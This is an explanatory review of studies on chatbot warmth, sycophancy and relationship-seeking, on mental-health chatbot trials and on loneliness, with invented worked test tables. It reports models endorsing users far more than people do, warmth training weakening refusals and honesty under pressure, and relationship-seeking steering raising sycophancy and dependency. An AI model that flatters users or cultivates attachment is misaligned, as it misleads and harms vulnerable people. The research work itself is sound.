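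The same review reports that 11 models studied by Cheng and colleagues (*Science*, 2026) endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, on average. If people approved of 40 actions out of 100, the models would approve of about 60. In experiments with 2,405 participants, advice that validated participants made them more certain they were right and less willing to repair a conflict. Developers replace their models every few months, so a team should test the model it plans to use instead of relying on this average.

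### Keeping both warmth and accuracy

The easiest remedy is to ask for warmth only where it helps. Shi and colleagues tested eight system prompts on GPT-4o-mini. A prompt asking for warmth in every reply lowered the model's trivia score from 73.2% to 62.0%, while one that reserved warmth for emotional content gave the best trivia score of the eight.

Prompts had less predictable effects on Llama-3.1-8B. The instruction to be warm everywhere raised its mathematics score from 39.0% to 64.6%, probably because the longer prompt encouraged it to reason in steps. The same instruction halved its medical reasoning score. No prompt eliminated sycophancy. Even with the best prompt, GPT-4o-mini chose the sycophantic answer in 89% of a set of forced choices.

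Better training examples can prevent much of the loss of factual accuracy. Shi and colleagues built 4,803 examples that resembled their test tasks. When they trained the three small models on uniformly warm answers to these examples, scores for trivia, common falsehoods and medicine stayed within 3 points of the originals.

Honesty under pressure was harder to preserve. One test first established what a model believed, then checked whether it would contradict that belief when pressed. Scores fell by 23, 9 and 13 points in the three uniformly warm models. The researchers also trained versions that matched their tone to the task. These were direct for mathematics, firm against false beliefs, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. Their honesty scores fell by 8 and 6 points in two models and rose by 20 in the third, but they expressed less empathy than the uniformly warm versions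 in nearly every comparison.

Training examples can also show a model how to refuse kindly. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) found that ordinary warmth training weakened refusals in some of the four small models they tested. They then rewrote the training conversations so the users were disagreeable and the replies were warm and calming. All four models became warmer and harder to talk into harmful answers than they had been before training, though their general knowledge declined slightly.

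Attempts to remove sycophancy by steering have been less successful. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (Ogasawara, Oozeer et al., 2026) reports how often a model preferred the sycophantic or the warm answer in multiple-choice tests.

| Steering | Sycophantic choices | Warm choices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 85.0% | 61.5% |
| Less sycophancy | 46.0% | 26.5% |
| More warmth | 84.5% | 66.0% |
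| Both, by adding the vectors | 51.5% | 30.0% |
| Both, with the best new method | 51.5% | 43.0% |

Subtracting the sycophancy vector removed more than half of the warm choices, because the sycophancy and warmth vectors point in similar directions. The new method treats them as separate coordinates, so that changing one does not change the other. It restored some of the warmth but left it well below the starting level.

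Anthropic's training of Claude is a more encouraging example. Sofroniew and colleagues compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 before and after the training that turned it into an assistant. They gave both versions a message from someone who had stopped talking to most people and wanted the chatbot not to object. The earlier version expressed concern but also spoke of maintaining a "special connection". The finished assistant said directly that it was worried about the isolation. The "loving" and "empathetic" vectors were highly active in both versions, so the franker answer didn't require suppressing them. This is only one conversation, but together with the results from better training data, it suggests that how much warmth harms accuracy and safety depends heavily on how a developer produces it.

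### A before-and-after test on 1,000 questions

Suppose a team has fine-tuned its student support chatbot on warm replies. The team should collect 1,000 questions with checkable answers on subjects students ask about, such as exam rules, sleep and medicines. It should also train a neutral version on the same conversations with the original replies, to separate the effect of warmth from that of retraining. If the warmth comes from a prompt instead, the team should compare it with a neutral prompt of similar length.

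Each version answers three forms of every question: the plain question, the question with a sentence expressing sadness, and the question with a wrong answer that the student claims to believe. The numbers below are invented, but the total increases are close to the averages Ibrahim and colleagues found.

| Form of the question | Original: errors | Neutral retraining: errors | Warm retraining: errors |
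| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 100 | 140 | 170 |
| With sadness | 110 | 150 | 220 |
| With a false belief | 150 | 190 | 260 |

Retraining alone adds 4 percentage points of error in each row. Warmth adds another 3 points on plain questions, but 7 when the student is sad or mistaken. A team that tested only plain questions would underestimate the error that warmth adds for those students by more than half.

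The team can estimate the uncertainty by comparing the answers question by question. Suppose that on plain questions the warm version makes 100 new errors and corrects 30 of the original's, giving a net increase of 70. With b new errors, c corrections and n questions, the standard error of the difference is:

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

This gives a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points. The 95% range for the 7-point increase is 4.8 to 9.2 points, or roughly two standard errors on either side, so the increase is very unlikely to be due to chance.

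If the warm version instead made 70 new errors and corrected 60, the increase would be 1 point, with a range from −1.2 to 3.2. The team could not conclude that warmth was harmless. If it had set a limit of 2 points, it would need to test more questions to show that the true increase was below it.

Emotional wording can mislead whoever marks the answers, so the team should reduce each reply to its factual claims before marking it. People should then read every pair of replies in which only one version was right. The first example has 130 such pairs, few enough to check by hand.

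The team also needs some questions where the student's stated belief is correct, because a chatbot that contradicted everyone would do well on a test with only false beliefs. Scoring the replies for harshness would catch a chatbot that corrects false beliefs harshly. Separate question sets should cover restricted requests and private information.

Another set should put ordinary medical questions inside distressed messages. When Shi and colleagues added emotional sentences to medical questions, the original Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 43% to 29%, and the model sometimes directed people to crisis services instead of answering. In their tests, the effect of an emotional sentence also depended on whether it came before or after the question, so the set should include both positions.

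The team should set limits on new errors before it sees the results. The limits should be stricter for dangerous mistakes, because ten new errors about medicines could do more harm than 70 about library opening hours.

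## Testing whether a support chatbot helps the people who use it

A support chatbot can answer every question correctly and still leave a distressed student no better off. A student who feels better after using it may have improved for other reasons.

Trials need a comparison group because many people improve without help. *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 977 distressed Israeli students, about a third of whom spent it on a waiting list. Of the 46 students on the waiting list who began above the cut-off for symptoms of post-traumatic stress, 25 were below it twelve weeks later. Distress rises and falls, and people tend to join trials when theirs is high, so their next score is likely to be lower whatever they do. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

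### What a sound trial needs

Researchers have to define whom they are studying, because results from mildly anxious students are a poor guide to how a chatbot affects people with severe depression. They then randomly assign participants to use the chatbot or join a comparison group. If the comparison group is put on a waiting list, researchers can account for changes that would have happened over time anyway. But people on a waiting list know they are getting nothing, while chatbot users get attention, reminders and a reason to expect improvement. To separate the chatbot's effect from these, researchers need to give the comparison group an activity that seems equally likely to help and takes about as long.

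Most trials measure symptoms with standard questionnaires. On the PHQ-9, participants rate how often they have had each of nine symptoms of depression in the past two weeks, from 0 for "not at all" to 3 for "nearly every day", for a total between 0 and 27. The GAD-7 works the same way for seven symptoms of anxiety, with a maximum of 21. Participants know whether they have been talking to a chatbot, so their hopes for it can affect how they rate their own symptoms.

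The analysis should include everyone assigned to each group, because people who find a chatbot useless tend to stop using it. *Supporting Student Mental Health With the Safespace Generative AI Chatbot* (Pinna, Galletta and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of severe dropout. Counsellors at a Swiss university offered the chatbot to 100 students. Twenty used it enough to be included in the analysis, and six completed the final survey. Even six positive responses could not have shown that the chatbot helped students in general.

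A trial should also check whether any benefit lasts, and count harms in both groups. Im and Woo (2025) reviewed 14 studies of chatbots based on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to question unhelpful thoughts and change habits that keep them distressed. Their review, *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, lists safety as "not reported" for 13 of the 14 studies.

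### Chatbots compared with a waiting list

The exception was the trial of Therabot, a chatbot that researchers at Dartmouth College trained on expert-written dialogues simulating CBT sessions. Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau recruited 210 American adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms and published the results in March 2025 as *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*. The participants had symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) describes them as diagnosed, but according to Psychiatric News (2025) they reported their own symptoms.

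The researchers gave 106 participants Therabot and put 104 on a waiting list. The app prompted its users daily for four weeks, then remained available without prompts for another four. On average, users sent 260 messages and spent about six hours with it. Their depression symptoms fell by 51%, anxiety symptoms by 31%, and concerns about weight and body image by 19%. These percentages describe the Therabot users alone, so they include any improvement that would have happened without the app. But the users improved significantly more than the people on the waiting list, and Im and Woo list large effect sizes, from 0.82 to 0.85.

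Staff supervised the chatbot throughout the trial. They intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. The trial therefore tested the chatbot together with a clinical team, and its results don't show that the chatbot would be safe alone.

Because the trial compared the chatbot with a waiting list, the benefit has several possible explanations. Daily prompts, attention from the research team or the expectation of getting better could have produced part of it, and a good self-help book might have worked just as well. One of the researchers called the results comparable to "gold-standard cognitive therapy", but nobody in the trial received therapy from a person. Heinz and colleagues call for a trial with an active comparison.

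Shoshani and colleagues ran a larger and longer trial of Kai, a chatbot that works inside WhatsApp and iMessage. They assigned students to 12 weeks of Kai, weekly group therapy or a waiting list. The table gives each group's average scores before and after the 12 weeks.

| Scale | Kai | Group therapy | Waiting list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anxiety (0–21) | 7.22 → 6.31 | 7.47 → 8.65 | 7.50 → 8.66 |
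| Depression (0–27) | 7.64 → 6.72 | 8.15 → 7.88 | 7.91 → 8.90 |

Kai's users finished about two points better off on each scale than the students who waited. Slightly more than half of that difference came from the waiting students getting worse, and Kai's users improved by less than one point. Kai may have protected its users during a stressful period, which would be a real benefit. Three months later, the difference was about the same among the 64% of students who answered the follow-up survey.

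The trial has weaknesses besides its reliance on self-reports. HCPLive identifies Shoshani as chief psychologist at Kai.ai, the company behind the chatbot, although an assistant with no link to the company handled the random assignment. The article calls the trial pre-registered, meaning the researchers filed their plans in advance, but it dates the start of data collection to 10 April 2025 and the registration to 12 May.

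### Chatbots compared with other help

A person choosing a support chatbot can usually use a free general assistant instead. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 185 adults to use ChatMind, a therapy chatbot, to use ordinary ChatGPT, or to complete assessments only. ChatMind uses solution-focused therapy, which helps people set goals and find small steps towards them. Both chatbot groups were supposed to have nine conversations in three weeks. The analysis covers the 147 eligible people who completed the first questionnaire.

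| Comparison | Difference in PHQ-9 change (points) | Effect size, depression | Effect size, anxiety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatMind against assessment only | −2.67 | −0.47 | −0.37 |
| ChatGPT against assessment only | −2.47 | −0.44 | −0.27 |
| ChatMind against ChatGPT | −0.19 | −0.03 | −0.11 |

Negative numbers favour the first option in each row. Only the two PHQ-9 comparisons with assessment alone showed statistically significant differences. Neither chatbot had a significant effect on anxiety, well-being or a second depression scale that also measures how much symptoms disrupt daily life.

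Even the result for ChatMind is fragile. Kuta and colleagues used a one-sided test, which can detect only improvement. After they corrected for testing several outcomes, the p-value was 0.046, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. A two-sided test would roughly double the p-value, putting it above the threshold.

Dropout was high, and the paper reports two sets of figures for it. The participant table lists dropout as 66% for ChatMind, 47% for ChatGPT and 44% for assessment only, while the text gives the shares who failed to complete the final survey as 36%, 40% and 35%. The paper's statistical test for unequal dropout matches the higher figures. With so many people missing, the remaining groups may no longer have been comparable.

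The near-tie between the chatbots also doesn't prove that they work equally well. The 95% range for the difference runs from 2.6 points in ChatMind's favour to 2.2 points in ChatGPT's. Kuta and colleagues describe the study as a pilot, and they planned a sample large enough to detect only a very large effect (1.24 standard deviations). Still, a company that charges for a specialised chatbot would need better evidence than this to show that its product works better than a general one.

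*Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2026) provides a stronger test of whether conversation adds anything. The researchers gave 540 American adults with raised anxiety or depression either Limbic Care, a chatbot app, or a digital workbook with the same CBT lessons and exercises. Over six weeks, app users spent an average of 61 minutes with the material, while workbook users spent 16.

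The extra time did not lead to greater improvement. Anxiety fell by 2.46 points with the app and 3.13 with the workbook, while depression fell by 2.67 and 2.68. The team's statistical analysis showed no difference between the groups on either scale. Similar shares of each group, 37% and 38%, reported an adverse event, whether or not it was related to the product. The company that makes Limbic Care ran the trial and had predicted that the app would do better, so bias is an unlikely explanation for the similar results. But the trial had no untreated group, so both groups might have improved without either product.

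Group therapy was a weaker comparison in the Kai trial than it sounds. Students attended an average of 10.3 of the 12 sessions, yet their anxiety rose as much as that of students on the waiting list. Each session lasted 90 minutes and had about 20 participants, which left little time for any one person's problems. Kai's users spent nearly as long with it, 82 minutes a week, but they could choose when to write and got personalised replies. Kai did better than group therapy on anxiety, but its 0.65-point advantage on depression was not significant after correction for testing several outcomes. The trial compared Kai with only one large-group programme, and a psychologist working with individuals might have done much better.

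### What the trials show together

*Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 14 randomised trials. It found an average benefit of 0.30 standard deviations, with a 95% range from 0.004 to 0.59. The average was 0.49 for depression alone. The estimate for anxiety, 0.43, was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

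Effects varied widely around the average. Zhang and colleagues calculate that the true effect in a new, similar setting could plausibly lie between −0.85, a serious harm, and 1.67, a very large benefit. The trials were also very different from one another. One tested a 20-minute conversation with the companion app Replika, another used ChatGPT to explain anaesthesia to patients before surgery, and others involved students practising spoken English.

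The quality of the evidence was also poor. Zhang and colleagues rated five trials at high risk of bias and had some concerns about the other nine. Statistically significant results were about 3.5 times as likely as others to appear in the analysis, which suggests that some nonsignificant results went unpublished. Correcting for this did not lower the average. The paper gives a total of 6,314 participants, but the sample sizes it lists for the 14 trials add up to 2,375. The larger total probably includes the same people once for each outcome.

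Another meta-analysis, *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, found a benefit of 0.40 for depression across ten studies and almost none (0.03) for anxiety across eight. Kai's results for anxiety are therefore unusual. The evidence for a modest, short-term effect on depression is more consistent, though much of it comes from studies that compared chatbots with little or no treatment.

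### What an effect size means for a person and a trial

An effect size is easier to judge in points. PHQ-9 scores in the trial by Kuta and colleagues had a standard deviation of about 5.7, so an effect of 0.30 is about 1.7 points (0.30 × 5.7). Someone who would otherwise have scored 10 would score about 8.3. That drop is slightly smaller than the 2-point drop from two of the nine symptoms each easing by one step, such as from "more than half the days" to "several days".

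Kuta and colleagues cite 3.3 points as roughly the smallest change on this scale that matters to a patient. An average of 1.7 points is well below that, but some people could improve by five points and others not at all. A small average benefit may also be worth having if the product is cheap, safe and available to people who would otherwise get nothing.

Small effects require large trials. The number of people needed in each of two equal groups is approximately:

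n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Here d is the effect size. The value 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect.

| Effect size | PHQ-9 points | People needed per group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.85 | 4.8 | 22 |
| 0.47 | 2.7 | 72 |
| 0.30 | 1.7 | 175 |
| 0.10 | 0.6 | 1,570 |

These are the numbers of participants who must finish the trial. If a third drop out, a team looking for an effect of 0.30 has to recruit about 263 people per group, or 526 in all, and the missing answers may still bias the result. Adjusting for each person's starting score reduces the number needed, often considerably. An effect of 0.10 is a realistic guess for the difference between two decent chatbots, and none of the trials above was large enough to detect it reliably.

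### Whether empathy is the active ingredient

If chatbots help, the reason may be their warmth, but it may also be that they teach exercises, prompt people to reflect and give them somewhere to write down their worries. To isolate the effect of warmth, a trial would give everyone the same exercises over several weeks, vary only how empathetic the wording was, and measure symptoms at the end. None of these trials did that. In the single-reply experiment with imagined setbacks described earlier, empathetic replies eased distress more than Socratic ones, but the replies differed in content as well as tone.

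Zhang and colleagues found that chatbots designed mainly for social interaction and emotional support had an average effect of 0.77, while those designed for specific tasks had almost none. Empathy could explain the difference, but it is only one of many possible explanations, because the two kinds of chatbot were tested in separate trials with different participants, problems and measures.

Some evidence from within trials suggests the opposite. People who sent more messages in Limbic Care's open-ended, empathetic conversation feature did not improve significantly faster. People who completed more guided sessions, which explore a problem and then suggest a suitable exercise, had larger falls in anxiety. But users chose which features to use, so those who picked guided sessions may have been more motivated.

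Empathy could also work indirectly, by creating a bond that keeps people engaged. Psychotherapists call this bond, together with agreement about goals and tasks, the therapeutic alliance. Therabot's users rated their alliance with it about as highly as patients usually rate theirs with a human therapist. *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, a second report on the Kai trial by Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, found that students who felt a stronger alliance used Kai more and improved more.

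That makes the alliance a plausible mediator, a step through which the chatbot produces its effect. But students were not assigned to feel a strong or weak bond, so those who were already getting better may have felt warmer towards Kai as a result. Lonely students also spent about twice as long with it each week as the least lonely ones, 124 minutes against 61, and their anxiety fell more. Shoshani and colleagues attribute the larger fall to the greater use, based on an unplanned analysis. The Limbic Care trial is a reason for caution, because people spent nearly four times as long with the app as with the workbook and their symptoms improved no more.

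In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues (2026) distinguished between several feelings that might be grouped together as empathy. They paid 125 adults to use a chatbot for two weeks. Feeling "heard and validated" was the strongest predictor of users' alliance with the chatbot, but people who felt this at first did not improve significantly more. People who thought the chatbot understood their concerns, or that its replies were personal to them, improved slightly more, with correlations of 0.22 and 0.29 respectively. The study had no comparison group and looked at many relationships, so these findings need testing in a proper trial. They suggest that a reply showing an accurate understanding of the user's problem may help more than one that simply says their feelings are valid.

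A team with a student support chatbot could test whether acknowledging feelings helps students by writing two versions of a six-week course, with the same exercises in the same order and replies of similar length. One version would acknowledge each student's feelings before every exercise, and the other would go straight to the exercise. A third group would get the exercises as a workbook, to show whether either version helps more than the exercises alone. The team should measure the alliance, meaning the student's bond with the chatbot, in the second week, before most of the change in symptoms, to check whether the bond came first. It should also survey people who stop using the chatbot, since the warmer version might appear more effective only because more of its satisfied users answered the final questionnaire.

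## Deciding how warm the model should be

A support chatbot can acknowledge that a student is having a bad week without joking, confiding in the student or saying that it missed them. Developers may be tempted to add these behaviors because users respond well to them at first. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested the effects of talking to a chatbot that behaves this way for a month.

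### Five levels of relationship-seeking

The researchers, from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, steered Meta's Llama-3.1-70B with a vector for relationship-seeking. Adding the vector made the model joke, simulate emotion, claim experiences of its own, disclose more about itself over time and express interest in its bond with the user. Subtracting it made the model formal and impersonal. They used strengths of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, where 0 leaves the model unchanged.

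The researchers recruited 2,028 UK adults, a group that matched the census on age, gender and race. They randomly assigned each person to one of the five levels, to emotional or political topics, and to a model with or without notes on their earlier conversations. Participants talked with the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Of the 1,996 who began, 91% finished. Another 1,506 adults had a single session and were due to answer a survey about a month later.

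The table compares the two relationship-seeking levels (0.5 and 1) with the two relationship-avoiding levels (−0.5 and −1), in points out of 100.

| Participants' ratings over the month | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding |
| --- | --- |
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Mood straight after a conversation | +2.5 |
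| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 |
| Reliance on the model | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

Participants found the relationship-seeking versions better company but no more useful. Some of the extra appeal may have come from the model flattering participants or agreeing with them more. When Kirk and colleagues raised the steering strength from −1.5 to 1.5, the model's average score on tests of sycophancy rose from 36.9% to 88.6%, though the trial used a narrower range.

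### Liking and wanting

Addiction researchers distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually go together, but a smoker can crave cigarettes that no longer give much pleasure. A company's usage figures show only that people came back, not whether they still enjoyed using the product.

In the trial, people found relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding ones in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Ratings fell by 0.17 points per session for the relationship-seeking versions and rose by 0.19 for the relationship-avoiding ones. At those rates, the gap would have closed after about eleven more sessions, but the trial ended before then.

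Sadness at the end of the week rose instead, by 1.9 points a week on average, and faster at higher levels of relationship-seeking. Growing attachment is not necessarily a bad sign, since people also become attached to good friends and good therapists. But participants' sense of being understood fell by 1.7 points a week, and it fell faster with the relationship-seeking versions.

The evidence that participants wanted the model more is weaker than the evidence that they enjoyed it less over time. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, and someone can be sorry that a pleasant paid routine is ending without craving it. So the researchers also tested behaviour. They told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the model or finish immediately. Pay was fixed, so participants who said goodbye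 spent extra time without being paid for it.

Overall, 44% of participants said goodbye. The odds were about twice those in the single-session study, which implies that roughly 28% said goodbye there. Participants were not randomly assigned to the two studies, so other differences between the groups might explain part of the gap. Relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions did not differ significantly on average, because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version. Of the people who said goodbye to that version, 15.8% felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions.

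The increased intention to seek AI companionship is firmer evidence because the comparison was randomised and accounted for people's initial intentions, and because a single session had no such effect a month later.

Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether their liking and their sadness rose or fell over the month. For 23%, sadness rose while liking fell, which the researchers call a signal of dependency. They estimate that relationship-seeking put one extra person in this group for every 23 exposed to it. When they compared relationship-seeking versions on emotional topics with relationship-avoiding ones on politics, the estimate was one extra person for every 11. The group includes people whose sadness rose and liking fell only slightly, so the result doesn't mean that 23% of users became dependent.

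### Why first ratings overvalue warmth

Developers commonly train models on people's judgements of replies in short, separate conversations. Those judgements reflect the 11-point advantage in the first session but not its later decline to 4 points. They also undervalue a plainer model, which people come to like more.

Suppose a plainer version of a chatbot gives better answers, which add 6 points to its user ratings in every session. The friendlier version still wins by 5 points in the first session, but by the twentieth it loses by 2. A company that trained only on first-session ratings would keep making its chatbot friendlier, even though its regular users would prefer the better answers.

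Released models have become friendlier. Kirk and colleagues gave the same 100 prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and had GPT-4.1 score the replies for relationship-seeking from 1 to 10. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year. The median 2025 model was about as friendly as Llama steered at a strength of 0.28, and so already friendlier than unsteered Llama. The researchers suggest that training on short-term preferences may be responsible, but they did not test this. The estimate is rough because it depends on one model's scoring of single replies, and it doesn't cover models released since.

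### The level with the most appeal

Engagement, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship were all highest at a relationship-seeking strength of 0.5 and lower at 1. The researchers compare this with the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people may feel at a robot that looks almost human. They tested only five strengths, so the true peak could be some way above or below 0.5.

In this trial, people enjoyed the chatbot most and became most attached to it at the same level of warmth, so a developer can't count on finding a level that gives the most enjoyment with the least attachment. A team that adjusted its chatbot's warmth until engagement stopped rising would probably end up at the level that maximised both. A typical 2025 model, at about 0.28, is already close to it.

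The vector also combined several kinds of behaviour, so the trial can't show which mattered. Nobody has yet shown whether acknowledging feelings without claiming to share them produces the same curve.

Giving the model notes about the user had mostly no effect. Among people whose model had no notes on them, the relationship-seeking versions still seemed 13 points more personalised than the others.

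### Health and beliefs after a month

The researchers combined standard questionnaires into one score for emotional health (mainly depression, anxiety and wellbeing) and another for social health (loneliness and social connection). Relationship-seeking made no difference to emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, 95% range −0.05 to 0.05) and no clear difference to social health (0.04, −0.02 to 0.10). These ranges rule out all but a very small average effect over a month. But everyone in the comparison talked to a chatbot, so the result applies only to how the chatbot behaves, not to whether people should use one.

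People who discussed their emotional lives ended the month with slightly lower emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with people who had only one session, the political group did slightly better and the emotional group about the same. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the personal conversations did no direct harm but took up time that people could have spent better. This interpretation is tentative because it relies on comparing two studies with separately recruited participants.

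Relationship-seeking models changed users' beliefs more than their health. Most people still saw the model as a tool, but those with relationship-seeking versions moved 14.5 points closer to seeing it as a friend. They also rated AI as seeming more conscious (by 11.0 points) and believed more strongly that it really is conscious or has feelings (by 4.9). Everyone used the same underlying model, so these higher ratings did not reflect better evidence. The belief that AI really is conscious did not change significantly after a single session. A company that chooses its chatbot's tone therefore also influences what regular users think the chatbot is.

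### Why experiments on loneliness disagree

The best case for a warm companion comes from short experiments, several of which Julian De Freitas and colleagues report in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026). One 15-minute conversation with an empathetic, upbeat chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can an AI chatbot be your friend*, a helpful but unempathetic version had a small effect and a deliberately useless one had none, so warmth seems to have contributed. Daily conversations over a week also reduced loneliness. However, comparing feelings before and after a conversation can't show how long the relief lasts, and a week is too short to show long-term effects.

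Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues tested for more lasting relief from loneliness in 296 first-semester university students (UBC News, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, 2026). Every day for two weeks, the students texted a randomly chosen peer, chatted with an AI designed to be an ideal supportive friend, or wrote one sentence in a journal. Only those who texted a peer became less lonely. The comparison may have favoured the peers, because the paired students had met briefly in person beforehand (*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, 2026). A peer can also introduce someone to other people, which a chatbot can't do however warm it is.

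*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI that was closer in design to the British one. The researchers randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks by text, with a neutral voice or with an expressive voice, and to have conversations on personal, non-personal or open-ended topics. None of these conditions had a significant effect on how people fared. People who chose to use the chatbot more became lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more, but they may have turned to it because their lives were already going badly.

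A much larger French trial found harm. For *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked half of their participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. The others carried on as usual. The people asked to talk to AI became lonelier and less satisfied with life, and ate more dinners alone. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the trial had 12,365 participants and that those asked to talk to AI found the conversations pleasant. Fréget suggested that some conversations may prolong brooding and leave people less inclined to go out.

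The harm may have been very small. The trial's registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), describes a planned sample large enough to detect a difference of only 0.06 standard deviations. The researchers never saw the conversations, so they can't tell whether the warmest chatbots did the most harm.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, whose members also saw more people in person. Their mood and wider psychological wellbeing did not change significantly. Dolan (2026), in *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing*, notes that the researchers had planned a study large enough to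 detect effects of 0.30, so the 0.10 estimate needs to be replicated.

Most of these participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, not company. In written comments, some who gave it up for two weeks said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. Making a chatbot less friendly would not prevent this kind of loss of contact with other people.

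Much of the disagreement probably comes from the trials' different comparison groups. If talking to a chatbot takes time away from other people, warm and cold versions will both do so, and comparing them will show no difference. The same harm can show up when researchers compare chatbot users with people living as usual, as in France, or with people who have stopped using AI. It also matters when loneliness is measured, because a conversation can ease it for an evening and leave the person just as lonely a month later.

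The amount of use also varied. The British participants talked for only five to ten minutes a day, which leaves plenty of time for friends, while the French participants could talk for as long as they liked. A chatbot's purpose may also matter. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports that students assigned to Flourish, an app built to support wellbeing, scored 0.33 standard deviations higher on positive feelings after six weeks than a comparison group.

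None of these trials is a good guide to how warmth affects people who are severely isolated or clinically ill. They are a small part of a sample that resembles the general population, so an average can hide how they respond. The British researchers also paid people to have conversations that many would not have sought. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) concludes that it matters whether people chose the conversation, although it finds that assigned conversations also shift people's preferences.

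Observational studies include people who use companions by choice, but they have other weaknesses. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained companionship on Character.AI with lower wellbeing about a year later, but only 439 of the 1,182 people first surveyed completed the follow-up. In a year-long study of more than 2,000 adults, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* found that chatbot use predicted later loneliness on one measure, and that feeling disconnected, a separate measure, predicted later chatbot use.

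The British dose-response curve comes from one base model, which is much less capable than the leading chatbots of late 2026. A better model might be more useful at every level of warmth, or its friendliness might be more convincing. The best level for a developer's own product will probably differ from 0.5 or 0.28.

### Choosing a level for a student chatbot

A team can choose how warm the model should be by adapting the student trial proposed earlier, which compares a plain chatbot, an acknowledging one and a workbook. The team adds a friendly chatbot that uses jokes, affection and personal chat, and writes a prompt for each of the three chatbots. None of the chatbots claims to have feelings or to have missed the student.

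Before any student uses the chatbot, about ten people should rate sample replies for warmth, relationship-seeking and clarity, without knowing which prompt produced them. Kirk and colleagues ran a calibration study with 297 people for the same purpose. If raters can't tell two versions apart, a trial comparing them would waste time. If the friendly version is also less clear, the trial couldn't separate the effect of warmth from the effect of clarity. The team should run its accuracy tests then too.

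The team also needs to check that each version keeps its tone when users try to change it. In the British researchers' simulated conversations, users asked the model to talk like a close friend or act more like a tool. Models that relied on prompts shifted by 3.9 to 4.5 points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model shifted by less than 0.25. A student could therefore make a plain, prompted chatbot friendly with a single request, and the team has to decide whether to allow that.

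Next, the team randomly assigns students to one of the three versions or to the workbook. Comparing the chatbot groups with the workbook group can reveal harm that all the versions share. The trial should last at least four weeks, with another survey a month or more after it ends. Students rate the chatbot in the first session and every week. They also report how sad they are when the week's conversations end and how many hours they spend with other people, and they complete a wellbeing questionnaire at the start and end of the trial. The results below are invented.

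| Measure | Workbook | Plain | Acknowledging | Friendly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engaging, first session (0–100) | 50 | 58 | 66 | 72 |
| Engaging, week 4 (0–100) | 48 | 61 | 66 | 64 |
| Gain in wellbeing (0–100) | 3 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Sadness at the end of week 4 (0–100) | not asked | 30 | 32 | 41 |
| Change in weekly hours with other people | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The acknowledging version is the best choice, although the team would choose the friendly one based on first-session ratings alone. By week 4, students find the acknowledging version slightly more engaging, and the friendly one has made them sadder at parting and reduced their time with other people, with no extra gain in wellbeing.

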